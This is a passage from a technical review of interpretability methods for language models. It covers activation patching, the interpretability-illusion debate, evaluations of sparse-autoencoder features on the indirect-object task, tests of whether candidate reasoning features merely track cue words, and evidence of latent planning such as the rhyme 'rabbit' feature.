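2. They run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
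3. They run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. Later layers then work from the new value.

If $LD$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in each run, the recovery score is

$$R = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

Suppose $LD$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt and -3.5 on the corrupted one, and copying one head's output raises it to -1.4. This closes 2.1 of the 7-point gap, so the score is 0.3, although the model still ranks "John" higher. A negative score means that the copied activation pushed the model further towards "John".

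For an SAE feature with direction $d$, the patch adds $(f_{clean} - f_{corrupted})\,d$ to the activation. Patching can only test information that differs between the two prompts, so a feature that responds to "gave a drink to" scores close to zero, much as it would under mean ablation over IOI prompts.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the model needs the component to keep the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the two tests can give different results, using a small circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace". An attention head passes on "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer fires when it receives both words. Noising the head, the neuron or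 either word breaks the circuit, so all are necessary. Denoising restores the behaviour only at the neuron, because the head supplies "Nobel" without "Peace".

Conversely, when a component has a backup, as the name movers do, restoring it may be enough to recover the name, but breaking it may change little. So a "Mary" feature that restores the name but does little harm when corrupted may have a substitute elsewhere.

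The copied activation is also sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts share, including the sentence structure and the phrase before the name. A feature that changes the prediction from "John" to "Mary" on this pair might have no effect in a different kind of text, such as a recipe.

### The neuron that fires before "an"

The closest precedent for the "Mary" feature is a neuron that two researchers found at a 48-hour hackathon in 2023. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word it has not written yet. They struggled to find a prompt on which GPT-2 small gave "an" a higher probability than "a", so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

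The clean prompt was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", and the model gave "an" a 64% probability of coming next. Without the first sentence, other continuations, such as "up", were more likely than "an". The corrupted prompt replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model predicted "a".

The researchers first patched whole layers. Restoring the neurons of layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a". They then patched that layer's neurons one at a time, which is possible because neurons in the same layer don't affect one another. Neuron 892 recovered 50% by itself, so the layer's other neurons added nothing overall.

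This logit difference could rise because the neuron directly raises the logit for "an", lowers the logit for "a", or activates a later neuron that raises "an". To check for a direct effect, the researchers projected the neuron's output direction onto the vocabulary. The projection was higher for "an" than for any other token, and no other neuron had a higher projection onto "an". The neuron therefore promotes "an" directly, along with variants such as "An".

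They also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. The trend was noisy, probably because other components also influence the choice. "An" was the top prediction only 1,500 times, although it occurred 12,000 times in the text.

Readers of the write-up raised several objections:

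- One asked whether the researchers had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. They replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. They agreed that patching showed the neuron's importance only on this particular prompt, which was why they had also checked its weights and its behaviour on other text.
- Another pointed out that the token "an" can begin a longer word, such as "antagonistic". A prediction of the token is therefore not always a prediction of the article.
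- A third asked how the remainder of layer 31's contribution was divided, because the logit lens suggested a much larger effect than the neuron's patching score. The researchers explained that the two graphs used different scales. They were unsure why patching the layer recovered only half the difference, but suggested that a later layer might go on promoting "a" in the corrupted run.
- The same reader asked why they had not divided the projection by the length of the neuron's output vector, since a network can make that vector longer and the activation smaller without changing the result. The researchers answered that, of two neurons pointing the same way, the one with the longer vector has more effect on the logit.

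The last dispute has no winner, because neither measure is enough without knowing how active the neuron usually is.

The researchers also looked for what activates the neuron. The residual stream began to align with the neuron's input weights at layer 16, and no single earlier layer was mainly responsible. Those weights point partly towards "an", so the researchers suspected that the neuron partly amplifies a prediction already under way. If so, the neuron helps the model write "an", but other parts of the model compute that "an" is needed.

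Next they searched for similar neurons. For each token, they found the neuron with the highest projection and measured its margin over the second-highest. One result was neuron 1921 in layer 28, for "though", but its activation tracked the model's predictions much less closely because it also promotes "however". They then ran a stricter search, which required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match and ranked pairs by the margins in both directions. In the top five pairs, activation correlated strongly with prediction. A "Mary" feature and its token should also have to be each other's best match.

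Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, followed up on this work by asking which attention heads activate such neurons. They took up to 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron and measured how far each head's output pointed along the neuron's input weights. Different heads sometimes activated the same neuron in different contexts. One head activated a neuron for "number" in phrases like "debuted at number one", and another activated it in phrases like "passport number".

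GPT-4's descriptions of these contexts predicted a head's activity on new passages only slightly better than chance, with an average score of 0.575, where guessing scores about 0.5. Zeroing a head lowered the word's probability more on passages where the head was active, though the drops were small. A "Mary" feature may likewise have several triggers, so finding one phrase that activates it wouldn't rule out others.

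### A patch can open an unused pathway

A patched activation mixes two runs, so it may be unlike anything the model normally produces. This problem becomes serious when researchers patch a single direction within a component. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, includes a general warning about it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how it can produce a convincing but false result.

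To patch from run A into run B along a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers replace B's activation $h_B$ with

$$h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with $h_A = (2, 0)$ on one prompt and $h_B = (-2, 0)$ on the other. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but it is causally disconnected because no later component uses it. The second coordinate equals the activation's effect on the logit difference, but it is dormant because it is zero on both prompts.

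| What is patched from A into B | Result | Effect on the logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (-2, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (-2, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 2) | 2 |

A and B differ by $2\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal, entirely because their first coordinates differ. The patch writes that difference back along the diagonal, which changes both coordinates. The new second coordinate then affects the output, although it had no effect in either original run. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the diagonal encodes the answer.

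This can easily happen in layers of neurons. Each such layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations cannot affect the rest of the model. Researchers also use methods that search for directions with large effects, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

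Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the IOI position signal, which indicates the order of the two names. They patched between prompts that differed only in whether they began "Then, Mary and John went to the store" or "Then, John and Mary went to the store". A successful patch makes the model choose the repeated name. They searched for one direction among the neurons of layer 8, which contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

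In the table, "fall" is the percentage drop in the logit difference. A fall above 100% means that the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

| What is patched | Fall | Wrong name chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All neurons in layer 8 | -8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
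| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, part the name movers don't read removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction among the neurons loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer, even though the direction looks meaningful by itself. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in both comparisons. DAS found both directions, so it can find real signals as well as illusory ones.

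Alternatively, the layer may contain two position signals whose effects normally cancel, and the patch may change only one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the same mathematics, but think it unlikely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They also expect such a direction in nearly every layer of neurons between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be odd if all those layers contained cancelling signals.

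### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation spread over many neurons will usually have a disconnected part. Removing that part could make a valid direction look spurious.

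Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a three-neuron network from the original paper. For an input $x$, the neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the third neuron carries the signal. If $x$ is 1, patching that neuron from a run where $x$ is 5 gives an output of 5. When they remove the disconnected part of the neuron's direction, the output is only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the neuron that carries the signal.

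But their result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its new length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, changes the three values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and returns the output to 5. The toy network also doesn't show that the test works, because only one direction affects its output. Every direction with a connected part reduces to that one, so the illusory direction passes too.

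Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the IOI evidence. The direction among the neurons made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by half while the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

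The two groups agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, but patching one among that layer's neurons did so in only 4%. Patching a single head in layer 8 was never enough to change the answer, so the position signal seems to be spread across several heads. Whatever the direction among the neurons is called, its patching result is poor evidence that the model normally uses it.

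Several checks can help a researcher avoid the same mistake with a name direction:

- Patch the whole component as well. If that has no effect, the direction needs further evidence.
- Remove the part that later components cannot read, then repeat the patch.
- Measure how much the remaining part varies between prompts in normal runs. If it barely varies, it is dormant.
- Search in the residual stream where possible, because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it.
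- Test the direction on names and sentence templates that the search did not use.
- Compare it with what other components read and write. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads write along the residual stream direction, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. For random directions, the figure would be about 0.03.

An SAE feature could have a related problem because its encoder and decoder vectors differ. The encoder might detect information that later layers don't use, while the decoder vector points in a direction that does affect them. Researchers can check for this by measuring whether the original activations already differ along the decoder vector between the two prompts.

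### Judging SAE features against labelled ones

Patching can also show whether swapping one name feature for another has the same effect as changing the name in the text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) made this comparison on the IOI task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They first built reference features from prompts labelled with the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

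The reference feature for an indirect object "Mary" is the average activation on prompts with that indirect object, minus the average on all prompts:

$$u_{Mary} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{indirect object is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The subtraction removes anything common to all the prompts, such as "gave a drink to". The researchers approximate an activation by adding three features, one for each attribute, to the overall average. They change "Mary" to "Susan" by subtracting $u_{Mary}$ and adding $u_{Susan}$.

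Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) judged an edit by whether the model then predicted the same token as it did when they copied in the real activation from a prompt containing "Susan". They edited heads with the same role together because changing one head has a small effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they report agreement above 80% for these reference edits.

SAE features come without labels, and several may together represent one name. So for each edit, the researchers used an algorithm to remove and add a few features, bringing the activation as close as possible to the target. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed, because an edit that replaced everything could succeed without showing that the SAE had separated the name from the other information.

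In the 2024 version, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fell short of the reference features. The 2025 version added two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, which were competitive with the reference features while changing at most two features per edit. The match was closest when the algorithm could choose any active features. A harder test limited it to the features whose firing best matched the names.

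These good results apply to SAEs trained on IOI prompts. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse, and in the 2024 experiments researchers often had to change 32 or more of their features to see a noticeable effect. The "Mary" feature in the running example could come from either kind of SAE, and success with one kind wouldn't guarantee success with the other.

The earlier version also describes a name signal that SAEs tend to miss. The attention of name mover 10.0 depends on information about both the indirect object and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs had clear features for many indirect objects but few for repeated names. Makelov and colleagues noticed that the indirect object's signal was slightly larger, and when they shrank it, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names. An SAE may therefore have a clear feature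 for "Mary" and none for "John", even though the head uses both names.

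## Evidence from prompts that separate the name from its usual context

Activation patching between two IOI prompts can't test anything the prompts have in common, such as the phrase "gave a drink to". To test the phrase, researchers need some prompts that contain the phrase but not the name, and others that contain the name but not the phrase. They can then check where the feature fires and what it does there.

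### A set of prompts for the "Mary" feature

The table shows whether the feature should be on at the last word of each prompt under each explanation. "Lead-in" means wording such as "gave a drink to". Direct and indirect promotion share a column because they differ only in how the feature affects the output. The table is based on the assumptions that a promoting or suppressing feature is on when the model is leaning towards predicting "Mary", and that any unread information is about which name is correct.

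| Prompt | Model writes | Promotes "Mary" | Suppresses "Mary" | Records an earlier "Mary" | Responds to the lead-in | Unread information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | on | on | on | on | on |
| When John and Susan went to the store, John gave a drink to | Susan | off | off | off | on | off |
| Jesus was the son of Joseph and | Mary | on | on | off | off | on |
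| Mary was tired. The capital of France is | Paris | off | off | on | off | off |
| The dog was thirsty, so the farmer gave a drink to | the | off | off | off | on | off |
| John and Mary went to the park. Mary felt happy. John gave a drink to | John (wrong) | weak or off | on or off | on | on | on |
| Mary and John went to the park. John felt happy. Mary gave a drink to | Mary (wrong) | on | on | on | on | off |
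| Effect of removing the feature on the logit of "Mary" | | falls | rises | not specified | not specified | none |

The prompt about Susan is the simplest check. If the feature fires there as strongly as it does before "Mary", the label "predicts Mary" is wrong. The feature might still predict names in general. The prompt about the farmer tests this, because it has the usual lead-in but no name follows.

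A real feature may be a mixture of these pure cases. For instance, a suppressor that works like head 10.7 would not fire after "Jesus was the son of Joseph and", because that head only acts on words already in the text. Firing also reveals little about whether a feature promotes or suppresses a word, so researchers still need to remove the feature and check whether the word's logit rises or falls.

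Researchers need many prompts of each kind on varied subjects, because a single prompt can differ from the others in more than its wording. The prompt about Jesus also differs in its subject, so a feature for religion would fire on it too. Researchers also have to confirm that the model predicts the word listed.

A feature's label determines what a test prompt should keep constant. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature for particular words need not keep firing when the words change, while a feature for a grammatical contrast should. If the label is "the phrase 'gave a drink to'", the feature can fail to fire after "handed a cup to" and the label may still be right. If the label is "predicts Mary", the feature should fire after both phrases whenever "Mary" comes next.

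### Prompts the model gets wrong

When the model answers correctly, the name it predicts is the indirect object. A feature that identifies the indirect object and a feature that follows the model's own prediction will therefore fire on the same prompts, so researchers can tell them apart only when the model answers incorrectly.

Wang and colleagues built prompts that repeat the right name, and these are a convenient source of errors. The extra "Mary" cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model got about 23.4% of the prompts wrong. Its many correct answers to prompts with the same wording can be used for comparison.

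When "Mary" is correct but the model writes "John", a feature's firing is hard to interpret because the output is a sum of many contributions. The feature can promote "Mary" and be outweighed by others that promote "John", in which case removing it should lower the logit of "Mary" further. If the feature instead suppresses "Mary", it may have caused the error, and removing it should raise that logit. Errors where "John" is correct but the model writes "Mary" are easier to interpret. A feature that fires on those as strongly as it does when "Mary" is correct isn't tracking the correct answer. It might still be recording an earlier "Mary", which the prompt about France can test.

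Errors can mislead researchers who don't control the wording of their prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* compares GPT-2 small's features on 61 failures and 239 successes, and the feature most strongly associated with failure responded to the word "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature from the "keys" prompts didn't help; accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The study also counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so some failures may not involve the wrong name. Researchers testing the "Mary" feature should keep only the errors in which the model favours the other name, and compare them with successes about the same objects.

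### Candidate features for reasoning

The most developed version of this approach concerns reasoning instead of names. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method of finding "reasoning features" by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with activations on ordinary text. The features with the largest differences might track reasoning, or they might track words like "wait", "so" and "let", which are common in written-out reasoning. Similarly, a "Mary" feature might track the phrase "gave a drink to" instead of the name.

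Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions:

- It fires reliably on reasoning in many subject areas, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary, tone or style.

To find candidate features, the researchers took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from a set of reasoning texts and 1,000 from a large collection of ordinary text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. They kept the 100 features with the highest d. They repeated this with six models, several layers and two sets of reasoning texts, one about difficult mathematics and one about general questions.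 Two further runs ranked the features differently, bringing the total to 22 configurations.

The two sets of reasoning texts produced quite different candidate features. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same for both. A feature can fire on both kinds of reasoning without ranking in the top 100 for each, but the small overlap gives some reason to doubt that these features work across subject areas.

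### Inserting cues into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested the second condition by token injection. For each candidate feature, they listed the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages of ordinary text and compared the feature's activation on those passages with its activation on 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three of the words at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting one three-word phrase, and kept the result from the method with the largest effect.

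They called a feature token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. They called it "context-dependent" if the effect was smaller or not statistically significant. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.8 would mean that the average altered passage activated the feature more strongly than 79% of the unaltered ones, compared with only 58% for a d of 0.2.

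For each model, the table gives the percentage of candidates in each class, combining the layers and both sets of reasoning texts. It leaves out the two runs with other ranking methods.

| Model | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.2 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
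| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 31.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 | 50.5 |

Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to the inserted words, including weak responses, across the 14 main configurations, which used the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models. In those configurations, the inserted words had a large effect on 44% of candidates, a medium effect on 12% and a small effect on 18%. In the two Gemma 2 models, by contrast, large effects were rare and about half of the candidates hardly responded.

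Keeping the best of eight methods probably doesn't inflate these figures much, since chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2 with 500 passages in each group. The average activations deserve more caution, because a few very active features can dominate a mean. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so a few inserted words seem to reproduce nearly the whole difference. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which means insertion reproduced only about a third of the difference in medians.

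### Counterexamples from a language model

Some candidates did not respond to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these in each configuration by searching for counterexamples. The search resembles an earlier method from Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, which tests a feature's label on sentences chosen to be close to the label's subject without activating the feature. In the newer version, a language model writes the test passages:

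1. Gemini 3 Pro looks at the words and passages that activate the feature most and proposes a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It writes five passages that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrases five of the feature's strongest reasoning passages so that they avoid the pattern.
3. The researchers run the new passages through the model under study. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if it activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

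The search ends after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then decides whether the feature is genuine.

It judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations genuine, and it was highly confident that 236 of them tracked something else. It also rejected all 117 features tested in the other three models and all nine from the runs with different rankings.

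Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fires on "First, I need to" just as strongly when the writer needs to wipe a table as when the text goes on to solve an arithmetic problem. It doesn't fire on a paraphrase that leaves out the phrase but still contains the reasoning for dividing nine cookies among three friends.

Other cases are open to dispute. One of the false positives for feature 13118 is a step-by-step plan for packing fragile china, but Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning. For feature 1123, one of the original passages has a writer working out how to answer a question about recent advances in AI. The paraphrase states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, which keeps the conclusion but drops most of the reasoning, so not activating may be the correct response. Gemini both writes the passages and makes the final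 decision, which makes such cases harder to settle. The problem is smaller for names, because researchers can check directly whether the model's next word is "Mary".

### Amplifying the features

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the highest-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, to see whether the model would reason better. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so those two interventions probably damaged the model's output in general. The amplification results are weak evidence about what the features represent, and the researchers treat them as supplementary.

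Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, found the opposite with their own reasoning features. Amplifying these features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. The researchers also present evidence that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities.

These results are not conclusive either, because a cue can also improve performance. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, who replaced a model's stop marker with "wait" when it was about to end its reasoning. The model continued and solved substantially more mathematics problems. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could therefore lengthen its reasoning and raise its scores without representing the reasoning itself. The feature might also appear only in reasoning models, if only those models habitually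 write "wait" before checking their work.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

There is also a mathematical argument for expecting SAEs to find cues. An SAE has to rebuild each activation from a few features. A cue that is always the same needs only one feature, but reasoning whose form varies might need many.

Ma and colleagues make this precise with a simplified model in which the activation on a reasoning text is

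$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for the cue, which always has strength $a$. The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. Its average squared length is 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ directions at right angles to the cue and to each other. The SAE's dictionary already contains all of these directions, so the only question is which ones it uses.

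Many SAEs minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the feature activations. In this model, the best solution shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, which stays nonzero. The varied part has many coefficients with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so more of them are set to zero as the number of directions grows.

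Suppose the cue and the varied part are equally large overall, with $a = b = 1$, and the penalty is $\lambda = 0.4$. The last two columns show how much of each part's squared length the SAE keeps on average.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical coefficient | Cue kept | Varied part kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 64% | 1.2% |

The theorem gives an upper limit on the squared length that the SAE keeps from the varied part:

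$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{u}\,e^{-u^2/2}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This limit shrinks exponentially as the number of directions increases. A second theorem covers SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest coefficients. The share of the varied part that they keep is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With ten active features and 1,000 directions, that is about 17%. The varied part disappears because it is spread too thinly. This differs from feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one.

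The argument assumes that reasoning varies evenly over many directions. If the model had one stable direction for, say, abandoning a plan, that direction would behave like the cue and the SAE would keep it. The proof also starts with a perfect dictionary and doesn't model how an SAE learns one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not a complete account of training.

The theorem matters less for a name, because the unembedding has one fixed direction for "Mary", and a feature that promotes the name directly must point at least partly along it. An SAE can easily represent a fixed direction like this. The theorem matters more for a feature like "the indirect object, whatever the name", if the model represents that role differently for each name.

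### Whether firing on a cue makes a feature spurious

Token injection shows that a cue is enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature responds to nothing else. For example, the "Mary" feature might have these average activations (the numbers are invented):

| | Lead-in present | Lead-in absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model about to write "Mary" | 10 | 6 |
| Model about to write another word | 5 | 1 |

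Inserting the lead-in into unrelated text raises the average from 1 to 5. If the typical spread is 4, d is 1.0 and the feature counts as token-driven. But the feature's activation is also 5 higher when "Mary" is coming, with or without the lead-in. A feature that responded only to the lead-in would have the same numbers in both rows. Token injection can't distinguish these two features because it uses only the bottom row.

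Some response to a cue may even be useful. "Gave a drink to" makes a name more likely to come next, so a feature that helps the model estimate that likelihood should respond to the phrase. The feature above is an imperfect sign that "Mary" is coming, but it seems wrong to call it spurious.

Ma and colleagues used paraphrases to test what happens without the cue, but only for context-dependent features. They didn't test about 74% of the candidates in the main configurations this way, because those had already counted as at least weakly token-driven. Those candidates fail the second condition to some degree, but whether they also respond to reasoning remains open. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out features that respond to both tokens and reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many features. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves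 little room for an argument with several steps.

### Whether any single feature could pass

In the search for counterexamples, Gemini can write up to 50 passages of each kind for a feature, and the search ends once three of each kind succeed. A feature could therefore fail the test by misfiring on only 6% of these passages, but most features misfired much more often. In Ma and colleagues' figures for 153 features, 75% of the searches ended within two rounds, which means that at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind had succeeded.

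A feature may fail to fire on a paraphrase because the surrounding text has changed, not because the reasoning is gone. Tian and colleagues, who gave features a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, found a similar effect when they cut features' own example texts to a short stretch around the active word. Many features stopped firing on the shortened texts, and the researchers excluded them from the study.

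In a later experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Token Scale*, 2026) tested cues and reasoning separately for every feature they examined. They trained SAEs on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, some on single-token activations, as usual, and others on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. From each SAE, they chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice). A language model then rewrote 100 new passages of each kind twice, once to remove the usual cue words but keep the reasoning, and once to remove the reasoning but keep cue words.

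For backtracking, the best chunk-based feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the features from both token-based SAEs detected less than 5%. Wang, Yang and colleagues also averaged two rates across all five kinds of reasoning: how often a feature detected reasoning that had no cue words, and how often it stayed inactive when cue words appeared without reasoning. A feature that never fired would score 50%. The two token-based SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of a combined chunk-based design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

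The scores for token-based SAEs support Ma and colleagues' suspicion, since most of their candidates came from such SAEs. But the comparison favours the chunk-based features, because the passages without reasoning contained words that triggered the token-based SAEs and were not chosen to trigger the chunk-based ones. The scoring method also affected the results. When the researchers averaged one token-based SAE's activations over chunks before scoring, its backtracking feature did not respond to cues 24 percentage points more often, but it also detected 31 points fewer of the original passages.

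Even so, 66% is good evidence that a single feature can respond to a kind of reasoning without its usual vocabulary. This feature would probably fail Ma and colleagues' search, because it misses a third of the passages and Gemini needs to find only three such misses. A "Mary" feature that fired before "Mary" in two-thirds of the new wordings, and almost never before "Susan", would probably fail too, although "predicts Mary" would be a reasonable label for it.

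## Evidence that a feature predicts a word several tokens ahead

Suppose the feature from the running example also fires at "gave" in "John gave a drink to Mary", four tokens before the name. The next word there is "a", so a feature that helps the model predict "Mary" need not raise that name's logit yet, and the projection check may not detect it. The feature can affect the name in two ways. Attention heads at later positions can read what the feature wrote and carry it forward, or the feature can change the next few words, which then make a different name likely. Researchers can isolate the first effect by keeping the words in between fixed.

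Researchers use the term "latent planning" when a model's activations contain a goal that shapes the text it writes before reaching that goal. They disagree about how much evidence the term requires.

### Decoding a future word

A successful probe is the easiest evidence to get. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length or which of four animals a story would feature. They count better-than-baseline accuracy as planning. *ParaScopes* (2025) uses a similar definition and reports that information equivalent to at least five tokens of future text can be decoded from small models.

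In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that this definition is too broad. A model doesn't need a plan to continue the sequence "0, 2, 4, 6", but a probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers from the model's activations.

To test the animal example, they gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama 3 8B, the one model both teams studied, their probe had an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer, much like the original result. They then paired each prompt with one that had produced a different animal, and copied the second prompt's last-token activations into the first prompt in every layer. The model switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

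So the probing result held up, but the activations behind it had little influence. The patch covered only one position, and the model could still use information about the animal from earlier tokens, so the patch might not have removed all planning. But the sentences show little sign of planning. One introduces "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would fit many other animals.

### The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

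Rhyming couplets are a better test because the first line limits which words can end the second. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for possible rhymes were active before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict a layer of neurons' output from its input. Theirs had 30 million features across all layers. Working backwards from "rabbit", they traced which features had activated which others. On the newline token between the two lines, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which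 later promoted the final word.

The tracing describes an approximation of the model, so the researchers also intervened on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that suited "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

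Researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", ending with the injected word instead of a rhyme.

The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word when someone inserts the feature for it. The suppression experiment is better evidence about normal behaviour, because the "rabbit" feature was already active. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also chose their published case studies from successes, and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

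The "green" feature fires on the word "green" in many contexts, so the passages where it fires most strongly would suggest that it only records the word. A "Mary" feature could likewise record the name in one place and help the model produce it in another. Its label therefore has to reflect both where it fires and which word it concerns.

### "Accountant" before "an"

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

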